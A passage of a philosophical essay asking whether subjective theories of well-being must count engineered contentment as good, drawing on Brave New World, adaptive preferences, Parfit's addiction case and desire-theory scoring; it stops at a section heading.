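# Must Subjective Theories of Well-Being Count Manufactured Contentment as Good?

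## What do subjective theories of well-being say, and why is manufactured contentment a problem for them?

Well-being, or welfare, is how good a life is for the person who lives it. Theories of well-being try to say what makes a life go well in itself, as opposed to what tends to cause good lives. Winning the lottery, for example, helps only through what the money brings. Subjective theories hold that well-being depends wholly on the person's own attitudes, such as what they want, enjoy, value or approve of. This fits the common view that people have a special authority over their own good. But because these theories count a life as going well whenever it suits the attitudes of the person living it, they also seem to have the awkward consequence that a planner could easily create excellent lives by creating people whose attitudes suit whatever lives are available.

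Well-being is what is good for someone, which is narrower than what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Moral goodness and achievement also differ from well-being, since an upright life may not benefit the person who lives it, and a composer may write masterpieces through thirty miserable years. How good the world is overall is another separate question. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, shows this with wicked people who prosper, since things might be better overall if they fared worse. A critic who finds contented, engineered lives dismal therefore has to show that they are dismal for the people living them.

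### The main theories, and one life to try them on

Suppose Agnes, a village schoolteacher, has spent her evenings for twenty years writing a history of her valley, and she loves the work. She doesn't know that her main source, a parish chronicle, is an eighteenth-century hoax. She cares a great deal about teaching well, though on most winter mornings she would rather stay in bed. She has let her old friendships lapse and doesn't miss them. For amusement she keeps a tally, by colour, of the lorries that pass her window, and it delights her.

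*Hedonism* is the view that only pleasure and pain, broadly understood, make a life better or worse for its owner. For a hedonist, the evenings at the desk are good for Agnes because she enjoys them, and the forgery makes no difference as long as it never spoils her enjoyment. Whether hedonism is a subjective theory depends on what pleasure is. Some philosophers think it is a distinctive feeling, which a person could in principle be indifferent to. Others think that taking pleasure in something consists in having a favourable attitude towards it. Heathwood proposes that on a subjective theory, something is good in itself for a person exactly when she has a favourable attitude towards it, or when it contains such an attitude of hers towards something else. By this test, hedonism is subjective if pleasure is an attitude, but not if it is a mere feeling.

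The *actual-desire theory* is the view that people are better off the more they get what they in fact want, whatever that is. Its defenders count only basic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. In an example from *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005), someone wants to switch on a CD player only to hear a band. That person benefits from hearing the band but gets no separate benefit from switching on the player. Stronger desires count for more. A desire is fulfilled when the world matches it, whether or not the person feels fulfilled. Agnes wants a true history, so on this theory her book does her less good than she supposes, even if she dies happy with it.

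People often want things out of ignorance. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, imagines someone who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have become allergic to cherries. *Ideal-desire* theorists respond by counting only desires that would survive full information and clear thinking, or those that an idealised version of the person would approve. Agnes might well abandon the book if she knew about the forgery, and if so, these theories imply that finishing it does her no good, however badly she wants to.

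*Endorsement theory* centres on a person's judgment of their own life. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) begins its case for the theory by sorting mental states into feeling, wanting and thinking. Hedonism is based on feeling and desire theories on wanting, which leaves room for a theory based on thinking that one's life is good. On this theory, Agnes's life goes well because she looks back on it, judges it favourably and feels fulfilled by it. The philosopher L. W. Sumner, whose account Petersen (2009) examines, identifies welfare with authentic happiness, so the endorsement must also be authentic, meaning roughly that it is informed and the person's own. If learning of the forgery would destroy Agnes's satisfaction, her present satisfaction is weaker evidence that her life is going well than it appears.

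On the *value-fulfilment theory*, well-being consists in living up to one's own stable values. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius says that to value something is to have a co-ordinated pattern of emotions and motivations towards it and to take it as relevant to how one's life is going. Agnes's wish to stay in bed is only a desire, but teaching well is one of her values, because she plans around it, feels ashamed when she does it badly, and would mention it if someone asked how her life was going. Values come with standards, so Agnes could fall short of good teaching without noticing. Tiberius also requires that a person's values suit their emotional make-up and that the person can realise them together.

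Each of these views, with the possible exception of hedonism, makes Agnes's own attitudes decisive. *Objective-list* theorists deny this. They hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them, so the lapsed friendships are a loss to Agnes even though she doesn't feel the loss. *Hybrid* theorists usually hold that something is good for a person only if it is worthwhile and she cares about it. Teaching is good for Agnes because it meets both conditions. Friendships forced on her would do her no good because she has no interest in them, and the lorry tally does her no good because nothing about it is worth caring about. An actual-desire theorist has to say that if Agnes wants the tally for its own sake as strongly as she wants anything, it benefits her as much as anything does.

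### Why subjectivism attracts people

Subjective theories appeal partly because different lives suit different people. A touring musician and a monk might both be wretched if they swapped lives, and a theory that starts from each person's attitudes easily explains why. Desire theorists can also explain why objective lists look plausible. Nearly everyone wants knowledge and friendship, so nearly everyone benefits from them. Heathwood asks us to picture the rare person with no interest in either, and it is at least as plausible that knowledge and friendship would not benefit that person as that they would.

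Outsiders are also poor judges of what is good for a person. Heathwood describes two brothers in a dentist's waiting room, one enjoying the piped music, the other listening to a Mozart concerto through headphones. Their desires are equally strong, and they enjoy themselves equally. Mozart may be the better music, and the first brother may lack taste, but it is hard to say why he should be worse off. People who think he is may be projecting their own preferences onto him.

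The most influential consideration in the literature is the resonance constraint, the requirement that nothing can be good for a person who could not come to care about it. The philosopher Peter Railton gave the best-known statement of it, writing that dropping it would leave "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Heathwood supports it with the case of Henry, who reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is good for people, dutifully learns a vast amount about insects, and finds that he gets nothing out of it. He will never care about this knowledge, and it has no use in his life. Most readers agree that Henry has gained nothing.

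Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, doubts that the appeal to resonance favours subjectivism as much as subjectivism's defenders suppose. Philosophers use "resonance" for several different claims: that a good must fit the person, that it must not alienate them, that it must not leave them emotionally cold, or that they must judge it good. Someone who thinks pleasure is good regardless of anyone's attitudes can agree that whatever leaves us cold does us no good.

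Another gap matters more for engineered people. In every version Alwood lists, resonance is necessary for a benefit, but subjectivists also hold that the right attitude is sufficient once its object is in place. Henry's insects support the idea that a person must in some way welcome a thing for it to be good for them, but not that whatever a person welcomes is good for them. The worry about manufactured contentment concerns this second claim.

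### Ways of producing contentment

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes in response to the limits of what they can get. Manufactured contentment is satisfaction that someone deliberately produces by shaping people's desires or standards to fit the lives they will be given. Preferences can adapt without anyone deliberately shaping them, but the two phenomena overlap when an oppressor trains people to want little. It helps to consider the cases separately because how the contentment arose affects what a critic can say about it.

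In the most familiar kind of manufactured contentment, people adapt to hardship. Unable to get what they want, they stop wanting it. The happy slave discussed by philosophers is the extreme example. Such people have often spent years frustrated before they adapted, and some of their old desires may linger under the new ones. A critic can then point to a loss by the person's own standards. Even so, Heathwood, who defends the desire theory against many objections, lists this one as still open. A person who has adapted now gets everything they want, yet their situation seems unfortunate, and the theory may be unable to account for the misfortune.

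In a different kind of case, somebody rewrites an adult's desires. Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, imagines minor neurosurgery that makes a person desire everything that actually happens. Unlike users of the philosopher Robert Nozick's older experience machine, who get a false world that matches their desires, Forrester's patients stay in the real world and have their desires changed to match it. They are no longer frustrated, but they also have no reason to act and become lethargic. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a gentler version from the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a pill would replace his love of his family, philosophy and mountain biking with other attachments. The pill would raise his lifetime satisfaction, although his life would have been very happy without it.

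In these cases, someone can consider the change beforehand and refuse it. But it is difficult to turn that refusal into a general rule. If we judge a change of desires by the desires a person has beforehand, Forrester argues, nearly every change looks like a mistake, including a child's outgrowing the wish to be an astronaut. If we judge by the desires the person will have afterwards, easily satisfied desires are good ones to acquire, and desires that the world already satisfies are better still. That standard would recommend entering the machine.

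The last possibility is to create new people with fitted desires from the start, as with the conditioned castes in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. These people have no earlier desires that could be betrayed. In a contrasting case of Thomas Nagel's, a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented infant, and a custodian meets every remaining want. Nagel thinks this is a grave misfortune for the victim himself. Some of our pity surely comes from comparing the patient with the adult he was. We can't make that comparison with people who were never otherwise, so the critic loses the easiest explanation of what has gone wrong. Subjectivists also can't appeal to attitudes the person once had, as they can with an adapted slave or a patient of Forrester's.

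### The argument

The objection applies to any subjective theory, with the details changed to suit:

1. It is possible to create people whose attitudes fit their lives so well that they fully meet the theory's condition for well-being.
2. If the theory is true, people who fully meet its condition fare very well.
3. These people do not fare very well.
4. Therefore the theory is false.

The conclusion follows, so a subjectivist has to dispute a premise. The possibility claim is easiest to grant when the theory's condition is simple, as with pleasure or actual desires. Sumner's condition requires contentment that would last if the person learned the truth about its origins, and Tiberius's requires a settled system of values. A desire theorist who adds up satisfactions by strength could question whether people with a few weak desires would score highly, even though the link between meeting the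 theory's condition and faring very well might seem true by definition. The argument depends most on the claim that the engineered people fare badly, or at least not very well, and that claim rests on intuition. Critics often support it by asking whether we would want such a life for our own child.

This objection is harder to answer than a related one that Heathwood rejects. The related objection holds that the actual-desire theory is false because some desires are defective, meaning that satisfying them does not benefit the person, and the theory leaves no room for such desires. Heathwood has a reply for many examples. A thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river gets something good in itself, the end of his thirst, but then falls ill, which frustrates many of his other desires. The theory therefore already implies that he would have been better off not drinking. This reply does not work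 for engineered people, because their designers have ensured that satisfying one desire frustrates none of the others.

A subjectivist can accept the verdict and deny that these people fare badly. Heathwood does this for a range of unappealing lives, and explains our distaste by saying that we care about more than welfare. He says a life may be low in dignity and achievement, and we may not wish it on anyone we love, even though the person living it is very well off. He also thinks that satisfying desires implanted by advertising can benefit us. A buyer who gets the advertised gadget and stays glad of it is better off, on his view.

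Others would restrict which attitudes count, so that engineered ones fail to qualify. Ideal-desire theorists hope that information will screen them out, while Sumner appeals to authenticity and Tiberius to the fit among a person's values. But these restrictions can't presuppose which things are worth wanting. If being ideally informed partly means wanting worthwhile things, the theory is what Heathwood calls "closet objectivism". Tiberius accepts a similar limit. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her later book, *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, she holds that criticism of a person's values has to come from within that person's own system of values. If the whole system has been carefully engineered, there may be little in it to criticise from within.

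A more drastic answer is to give objective value a role. Forrester proposes that satisfying a desire benefits a person more, the more fitting the desire is, and grants that this abandons pure subjectivism. Aristotle's observation that we want things because we think they are good gives the proposal some independent support. People want to write a great novel, for example, because they think it would be good to write one, not the other way around. But anyone who takes this view must explain which desires are fitting, and risks telling contented people that their lives are poor by a standard they do not share. Tiberius describes the general dilemma. As theorists tie well-being more closely to people's actual psychology, it looks less worth aiming at, but as they move it further away, it looks less like something the person has reason to care about.

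One can also grant that the engineered people live good lives but deny that a world full of them would be good. The numbered argument does not infer a good world from good lives, but much of the alarm about manufactured contentment comes from making that inference. Heathwood points out that the inference needs a separate principle linking the welfare of individuals to the value of the whole, and suggests that the value of the whole may also depend on other things, perhaps even on whether the welfare comes from a pointless source. One can then say consistently that everybody in such a world is well off and that the world is sad. Welfarists will find this reply hardest to use, because they hold that only well-being ultimately matters morally, and so they cannot attribute the sadness to the lack of some other value.

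## Which cases test the theories, and what does each one show?

Critics of subjective theories mostly use examples to show that people engineered to be contented fare badly. Many of these examples come from writers who had other aims. Isaiah Berlin was trying to define freedom, and Amartya Sen was asking how to measure living standards. Jon Elster was attacking utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total welfare, and Martha Nussbaum was looking for principles fit for a constitution. An example that serves one of these aims may not count against a theory of well-being.

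### The contented slave and the resigned poor

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin described political liberty as the area within which a man can do what he wants. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard explains why Berlin withdrew that wording in *Isaiah Berlin on Negative Freedom*, published in Mises Daily. If people are free to the degree that they can do what they want, a ruler can free them by removing either obstacles or wants. On that definition, a master who conditioned a slave to want nothing beyond the day's orders would have set him free. Berlin found this unacceptable, and by 1969 he had changed the definition to the area within which a man can act unobstructed by others.

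The change works because freedom is plausibly about what a person could do, including things the person has no wish to do. Well-being is not obviously like that. Agnes the schoolteacher loves her valley, and it is hard to see how a morning coach she never wants to catch makes her life go better. So a subjectivist can accept everything Berlin says and add that the conditioned slave is unfree but satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* quotes a different question of Berlin's, about who or what controls what a person does or is. That question is closer to the worry about manufactured contentment, because it concerns the master's control over the slave's mind.

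Sen, an economist, was writing about measurement. The main example in *The Standard of Living* (Sen 1985) is someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has taught to be satisfied. Sen grants that happiness is valuable but denies that it is the only thing that counts, since this person's standard of living is plainly low. Separately, he argues that people whom society has defeated lose the courage to want what others confidently want, so "the battered slave" and "the tamed housewife" may get the little they ask for. If we compare people by how far they satisfy their desires, we will overrate how well off these two are.

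Part of Sen's argument relies on a subjective standard. He says that people who don't desire things beyond their means may still value them, and have merely given up hope. He contrasts their desires with what they would value on "serious and fearless reflection". An ideal-desire theorist or a value-fulfilment theorist could say the same. The point about desire therefore counts against the actual-desire theory, and especially against using strength of desire to compare people's welfare, rather than against subjectivism as a whole.

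Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) responds to observers who reported that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer for her family. They inferred that the idea of personal welfare might not apply in such societies. Sen replies that this attitude sustains unequal shares of food and medical care, so a lack of protest is no evidence of equality. He argues that illness and undernourishment are bad for people whether or not they say so, and concludes that any problem here is one for utilitarianism and welfarism in general. The example challenges subjectivism, though subjectivists can also find much to object to in the situation it describes.

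Elster, a social theorist, took his example from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the fox changes his mind unconsciously, in reaction to the discomfort of a frustrated wish. In *Sour grapes*, Elster (1982) asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the test of a just society if a lack of options has already shaped those wants.

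Elster's main illustration is the Industrial Revolution. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that villagers were content before it, and that industry then raised their wants faster than their incomes. They would not go back, yet they are less satisfied than before. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must conclude that the change made things worse. Elster rejects this because he thinks a large enough gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss of welfare. In putting it that way, he concedes that the contented villagers had more welfare. He disputes whether welfare should settle the matter, and someone who holds a subjective theory of well-being can dispute that too.

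According to the preface to a reissue of Elster's *Sour Grapes*, the utilitarian theory fails partly because the fox in the fable would have done better if someone had given him the grapes. This claim about welfare is probably true, but a subjectivist can explain it, since the fox wanted the grapes a moment ago and would enjoy them now. Elster also distinguishes adaptation, which a person's own mind produces, from other people's deliberate manipulation of wants. He condemns manipulation on grounds of autonomy and only "possibly" on grounds of welfare, which leaves open the question about manufactured contentment.

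The philosopher Nussbaum draws a political conclusion from similar cases. She criticizes *subjective welfarism*, the doctrine that all existing preferences count equally in politics and that social choices should add them up. She argues that anyone who accepts it has no basis for a radical criticism of unjust institutions, since oppression may have trained people to prefer what they get. Defenders of preference utilitarianism reply that deprived people seldom prefer their conditions to better ones. Such people put up with their conditions because they have no alternative or know of none, and the theory already implies that they are badly off. This reply works for many real cases but fails for anyone who knows the alternatives and still prefers the deprived life, which is the kind of person engineers of contentment would aim to produce.

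### How Huxley's castes come to like their lives

In *Brave New World* (Huxley 1932), planners begin shaping people before they want anything. Workers at a state hatchery fertilise eggs in glass. Eggs for the upper castes, the Alphas and Betas, develop into one embryo each. Eggs for the Gammas, Deltas and Epsilons undergo Bokanovsky's Process, in which shocks from X-rays, cold and alcohol make one egg bud into as many as ninety-six identical embryos. Each embryo then spends 267 days in a bottle. Technicians stunt the brains of the lower castes by slowing the pump that supplies their artificial blood, and the lower the caste, the less oxygen it gets.

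Some of the conditioning takes place in the bottle. Embryos intended for work in the tropics pass through hot and cool tunnels and receive painful X-rays in the cool ones, so they emerge with a horror of cold. Future rocket engineers, who will have to make repairs in mid-air, get more blood when their bottles are upside down. The Director of the Centre says that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

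After birth, or "decanting", the methods are cruder. Nurses put eight-month-old Deltas in front of roses and picture books. The babies crawl towards them, squealing with pleasure, until a nurse sets off sirens and then sends an electric shock through the floor. After two hundred repetitions they will hate books and flowers for life. The planners object to books because reading might undo the conditioning, and to flowers because enjoying nature is free and "keeps no factories busy". Older children learn their place from whispers under their pillows as they sleep. Young Betas hear that Alphas work too hard and that Deltas are not worth playing with, 120 times in one afternoon nap, three times a week, for thirty months. They are also taught nothing about how people used to live. In Chapter Three of *Brave New World*, the Controller dismisses Babylon, Jerusalem and *King Lear* with a wave of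 his hand and tells the students that this is why they learn no history.

In his 1946 foreword, Huxley says the purpose of all this is political. An efficient dictatorship would rule over slaves who need no coercion "because they love their servitude". Its managers would need, among other things, better techniques of suggestion, a science for matching individuals to jobs, and a drug like the novel's *soma*, more pleasant and less harmful than gin or heroin. He thinks they would need the drug because people need frequent holidays from reality, however well planned it is. This need suggests that the castes' desires do not fit their lives perfectly, which matters when philosophers use the novel as a test case.

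### Comparing the cases

The last row of the table is an invented case in which a planner shapes a person's desires from the start to fit a given life, leaving the person with no fear, pain or frustration.

| Case | Who or what shaped the desires? | Was there an earlier self to override? | Were better options available? | Do frustrated desires remain? | Is the object worthless or degrading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
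| Slave of a real master | Master, fear, habit | Usually | Yes, with freedom | Probably, in secret | Degrading |
| Resigned poor | Hardship and custom | Often | Yes, with social change | Probably | Rarely; the wants are modest |
| Fox and grapes | The fox's own mind | Yes | Out of reach | Not after adapting | No |
| Huxley's castes | The state, for stability | Barely; babies lose a liking for roses | Yes, but conditioning closes them off | Some, hence soma | In part |
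| Person fitted from the start | A planner | No | None the person could want | No | The critic can choose |

The slave, the poor and the fox all have earlier desires that a subjectivist can appeal to. So do the adults in thought experiments such as Forrester's desire machine and Derek Parfit's case of a drug that creates a craving and then satisfies it.

### Why a real slave is a poor test

A real slave is a very poor example of someone who meets a subjective condition for well-being, so his case does little to support the objection that subjective theories disgracefully imply that a happy slave is well off. Beatings hurt, so a hedonist counts them against his well-being. Even if he smiles at his master, he may badly want not to be whipped and not to see his children sold, and a desire theorist counts those frustrated desires. If he is afraid to say he is unhappy, his statement that he is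 content is weak evidence, and an endorsement theorist who requires authenticity will discount it. A value-fulfilment theorist would also count it against his well-being that he cannot protect the people he values.

The same is true of the deprivation that Sen describes. He calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched the African average. The neglect behind that gap kills women early, and they lose whatever satisfaction they would have had. Subjectivists can call this a disaster for these women even if none of them complained. Surveys are needed to tell how often hardship leaves people truly content, but while any of this suffering is present, we can't tell whether we pity people for their suffering or for their contentment.

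The critic therefore needs a case with no hidden discontent. Suppose a planner creates Ivo, whose only desire is to keep a row of wooden pegs upright in a windy field. The wind knocks them over and he sets them straight. He is never cold, bored or frightened, and nobody will punish him if he stops. He has no hidden wish for anything else. He knows how he came to exist and is glad of it, and he lives to be ninety. If Ivo's life is a poor one for him, his feelings and desires don't explain why.

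Many people will still feel sorry for Ivo, but their pity may depend on features that the story excludes. We picture ourselves in that field, where we would be bored. In our experience, adults content with so little have usually suffered an injury or given up on something, so we half expect Ivo to have some hidden sorrow. We may also be angry with the planner, but that is a judgment about the planner's conduct rather than Ivo's well-being. And if we ask whether we would want this life for our own child, we think of a child who could have had a different one.

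Changing one feature of Ivo's case at a time can help show whether people pity him because of the planner or because of the pegs. In one variant, the planner gives him a passion for the cello, which he plays well. Anyone who no longer pities him can't have been objecting to the engineering alone. In a second variant, Ivo is back with his pegs, but his odd desire comes from a chance mutation instead of a planner. If the pity fades, it was at least partly about the planner. If it stays as strong as before, it is probably about the pegs.

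Subjectivists shouldn't dismiss every such intuition as contaminated, however, because they also rely on invented people. Henry, who gained nothing from his knowledge of insects, is as invented as Ivo, and if we can't trust our reactions to invented lives, the resonance constraint loses much of its support. A subjectivist who wants to explain away the pity for Ivo needs to say which excluded feature is causing it and give some reason to think so.

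A successful objection therefore has to rest mainly on where Ivo's desires came from or on what he desires. He feels no pain, fear or frustration, and he had no earlier self to betray. The options he lacks don't help the objection much either, because he couldn't want them. Their absence bears more directly on his freedom, or on the planner's choice to make someone like him, than on how his life goes for him.

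An objection from origin is compatible with a broadly subjective theory, which can require that a person's attitudes be their own. But the critic then has to explain why a planner's influence makes Ivo's life worse for him when genes, parents and luck shaped everyone else's desires without having that effect. An objection from the object more directly challenges the claim that the right attitude is enough. It is also harder to argue for, because the critic has to say, against the subjectivist, that straightening pegs does Ivo little good even though he loves it and would go on loving it whatever he learned.

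## Does the desire theory rank an engineered population highly?

Ivo may not do well on the actual-desire theory, even though he gets what he wants all day long. He has only one desire, so if we weigh satisfied desires by their strength and add them up, his total may be low. How he and people like him fare depends on how we weigh and combine desires.

Heathwood sets out the simplest version of the desire theory. A person gains well-being equal to the intensity of a basic desire when it is satisfied, and loses the same amount when it is frustrated. The well-being in a life is the sum of these gains and losses, so someone with two frustrated desires of intensity 3 and no others has a well-being of −6. A person must also want a thing while they have it. Someone who wants fame today but no longer cares about it when it comes tomorrow gains nothing. Well-being depends on how long a person keeps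 wanting something once they have it, not on how long they waited for it.

Suppose Ruth, an ambitious architect, has ten basic desires of intensity 8. She satisfies six and fails to satisfy four. A planner created Odo with ten milder desires and arranged the world to satisfy them all. If all these desires last equally long, we can ignore duration when comparing the two.

| Person | Desires | Intensity of each | Satisfied | Gain | Loss | Net |
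|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 8 | 6 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Odo, moderate desires | 10 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Odo, mild desires | 10 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Odo, faint desires | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Odo leads Ruth only when the intensity of his desires is above 1.6, and below that she leads. At intensity 5 he is far ahead, with a score of 50. Ruth would need to satisfy nine of her ten desires to overtake him, since eight would bring her only to 48. Even if we ignored her unsatisfied desires, she would still score only 48.

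The phrase "engineered to want little" is therefore ambiguous. It could describe people with few or weak desires, who do score badly, or people who want things that are easy to supply. Ease of supply doesn't affect the score. A man may want his porridge as strongly as Ruth wants to build a concert hall. A planner who understood the theory would therefore make people with strong desires that are easy to satisfy.

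The rule also sets no upper limit on anyone's total. If Odo's desires are faint, the planner can give him seventeen of them, and he passes Ruth again. Ruth's total could also rise, reaching 80 if all ten of her desires were satisfied, but concert halls are much harder to provide than porridge. One could object that nobody can compare the strength of Ruth's desires with that of Odo's. The desire theorist would then avoid an embarrassing ranking, but could never say that one person is better off than another.

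Any limits on how highly the desire theory ranks an engineered population have to come from psychology. Heathwood thinks that people with unrefined tastes often do worse by the theory's own standard, because they get bored and because a cultivated love of Mozart tends to be more intense than a liking for piped music. But he adds that this is contingent. Someone who will never be able to afford the symphony is probably better off keeping the cheaper tastes, and the planner applies the same reasoning to a whole population.

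Heathwood also thinks that artificially aroused desires, such as the desire for a gadget from a late-night advertisement, usually fade once people get the thing. Under the overlap condition, having it then doesn't count towards their well-being. A competent planner would make sure that Odo's desires don't fade. It would be better for Ivo to want to be tending the pegs than to want them to be standing, because otherwise every gust would frustrate him until he had put them back. Heathwood suspects that it is probably impossible to have just one desire if having a desire is partly a matter of how one would act given one's beliefs, but the planner can give Ivo a few more.

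The scores so far are for single lives. A thousand Odos with moderate desires have more well-being than a thousand Ruths, both in total and on average. Only a principle that gives weight to something besides the amount of well-being could rank the Ruths higher.

### Satisfied desires that seem to do no good

Many philosophers think that adding up satisfied desires is the wrong way to score a life. Derek Parfit imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can satisfy at once because you will have ample supplies. If the drug does nothing else for you, it is hard to believe that your life has improved, yet each morning seems to add a strong, satisfied desire to the total.

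A defender of the rule could quibble about the size of the gain, since the craving begins before the injection and the rule subtracts for that interval. But we can change the example so that the addict wants to have the drug in the blood all day, and always does. Parfit's response was to count only *global* desires, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Most of us would rather not live as addicts, even with a steady supply of the drug. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) says that this argument does not persuade him. Even if the restriction handles the addict, it does little about Odo, because the planner can also make him want to live exactly the life he is going to have.

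The philosopher Christoph Fehige has a stranger example. Somebody paints the tree closest to Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want a red tree in just that spot. Most people will say this does Kate no favour, but the example mixes two issues, the pill that gave her the desire and the fact that she may never hear about the tree. It is doubtful that a satisfied desire does people any good if they know nothing of it. To deal with such remote desires, Heathwood proposes that what counts is a person's *believing* that they are getting what they want, so an uninformed Kate gains nothing. To isolate the effect of the pill, we have to tell her about the tree and let her be delighted, and then it is less clear that she has gained nothing. The amended theory also makes the planner's job easier, because the planner no longer has to supply what Odo wants, so long as Odo believes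 he has it.

Forrester's desire machine, which makes people want whatever actually happens, takes the same idea to its limit. Nozick's experience machine, which provides any amount of pleasure in a simulated world, is the standard case against hedonism. Desire theorists have often welcomed this objection, since people in the simulation don't really get what they want. *The Desire Machine* argues that they can't give the same reply to Forrester's device. Its patients really do get what they want, so hedonists and desire theorists alike seem bound to recommend it. We pity these patients for the kind of people they have become, whereas we pity Nozick's users for their circumstances.

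Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* describes how to raise total preference satisfaction with a very similar device, the preference adjustment machine. The operator deletes every unsatisfied preference, then adds preferences of maximum strength for whatever is already true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the user will passionately want it to be even, and if the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the user will want that too. Zinke notes that the total rises further if the machine also creates new people with such preferences.

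Desire theorists might reply that these machines don't produce desires. *The Desire Machine* describes a desire for something as a state that tends to make a person bring it about, and its patients no longer try to bring anything about. They want a chair kicked over when someone is about to kick it, and left standing if that person decides not to. This looks more like blanket approval than desire, and a desire theory need not give it much weight. I think this reply works against the machine, but it doesn't work against Odo or Ivo. Ivo, for example, gets up in the morning and goes out to his pegs, and he would be upset if somebody burned them.

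### Satisfying desires and creating them

Rawls objected that if satisfaction is what matters, people must be ready to abandon their convictions and attachments whenever different ones promise more satisfaction overall. The political philosopher Brian Barry replied in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989) that Rawls had picked the wrong reading of the theory. On the reading he thought more plausible, it is good for people to get what they actually want, which gives nobody a reason to look for new wants.

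On the *proactive* view, a person benefits from gaining a new desire that the world satisfies. On the *reactive* view, a person benefits only when desires they already have are satisfied. Heathwood's scoring rule is proactive, since a new satisfied desire adds to the sum just as satisfying an old one does. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) had already drawn the consequence that if prudent people act to get what they want, they will also, whenever possible, change their desires to fit what they get.

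The reactive view fits our reactions to Parfit's drug and Kate's pill. It also fits the ordinary thought that satisfying a desire means changing the world to match it, and that changing the desire instead is cheating. And it fits much of what draws people to subjective theories. If my good depends on what I care about, it seems odd that replacing those cares should make me better off. The philosopher Connie Rosati complains that in such cases someone has made the person fit the good instead of finding a good that fits the person.

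But the proactive view also has a lot in its favour. If Agnes's neighbour takes her to hear a choir and she comes to love singing, the neighbour has surely done her good, though she had no earlier wish to sing. Someone who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing something, and on the reactive view it is hard to explain what. Most of us also think that giving a person a desire that will be frustrated harms them, and it would be strange if giving them one that will be satisfied did not benefit them. Early death raises a similar difficulty for the reactive view, since it deprives a newborn of decades of satisfaction, nearly all of it from desires the child does not yet have.

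### Can a theory of well-being leave out manufactured desires?

The reactive view is appealing but hard to turn into a theory. Suppose a hypnotist makes Agnes want a brass barometer. Once she wants it, giving her one does her good, however she came by the desire. If her neighbour hears of the hypnotist's plan and can't prevent it, the neighbour does her good by ordering a barometer in advance. Both judgments are hard to reject, even for someone who thinks the hypnosis itself did her no good. A reactive theorist needs an account that allows for all three claims.

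Fehige answers with *antifrustrationism*, the view that frustration is bad for us and satisfaction merely prevents it. A satisfied desire leaves Agnes exactly as well off as she would have been without the desire, so the hypnotist does nothing for her, while the barometer saves her from a frustration. This view of life is extremely bleak, because a life in which every desire comes true is no better for the person than never having existed, and one disappointment makes it worse. It also doesn't lower Odo's rank. Ruth, with four frustrated desires, falls to −32, while Odo gets 0, the best possible score.

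Another approach excludes desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis. This gives the right verdict about the hypnotist but implies that the barometer does Agnes no good. The problem is worse in Odo's case. If none of his desires count because a planner gave them to him, then taking away everything he loves does not harm him by frustrating those desires. A desire theorist would then have to explain, without mentioning that Ivo wants his pegs, why it is cruel to burn them. People could also still gain by acquiring and satisfying new desires with acceptable causes, which the reactive view was supposed to deny.

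One could instead exclude merely possible desires, and judge how well off a person would be in any circumstances by the desires they actually have. If the hypnotist implants the desire and supplies the barometer, Agnes actually wants a barometer. She would then have been equally well off if he had given it to her without the hypnosis, because she would still have received something she actually wants. This view avoids counting the hypnosis as a benefit, but it implies that she would have benefited from a barometer that she had no use for and left in a cupboard. The philosopher Eden Lin has pointed out that people could even count as well off in circumstances that would have frustrated every desire they would have had there.

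Excluding future desires is closer to the original idea. The hypnotist then can't claim to be about to benefit Agnes, because she doesn't yet want a barometer, but neither can her neighbour. Excluding them also makes it hard to explain why people should save for wants they will only have in old age, and it makes how well Agnes's whole life goes depend on when we ask.

The most ingenious proposal makes well-being relative to the person assessing it. A desire counts from everyone's standpoint except that of a person whose present choice determines whether it will exist. The hypnotist, deciding what to do, must leave the new desire out. The neighbour, who can't affect it, may count it, and so may the hypnotist afterwards. This gives all the right answers about who benefits Agnes by giving her a barometer. Unfortunately, it means that the same life can be going well from one person's standpoint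 and less well from another's, even when they agree on every fact about it. And since Agnes has no control over the hypnosis, she ought to look forward to it as a benefit, while the hypnotist ought not to see it as one. Few people drawn to the reactive view by concern for Agnes's autonomy will be happy with that result.

Applied to engineered people, this last proposal restricts only the planner, who can't justify making Odo by pointing to the satisfied desires Odo will have. Once Odo exists, everyone, including the planner, has to count all of those desires when judging his life.

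### Moving the restriction into reasons for action

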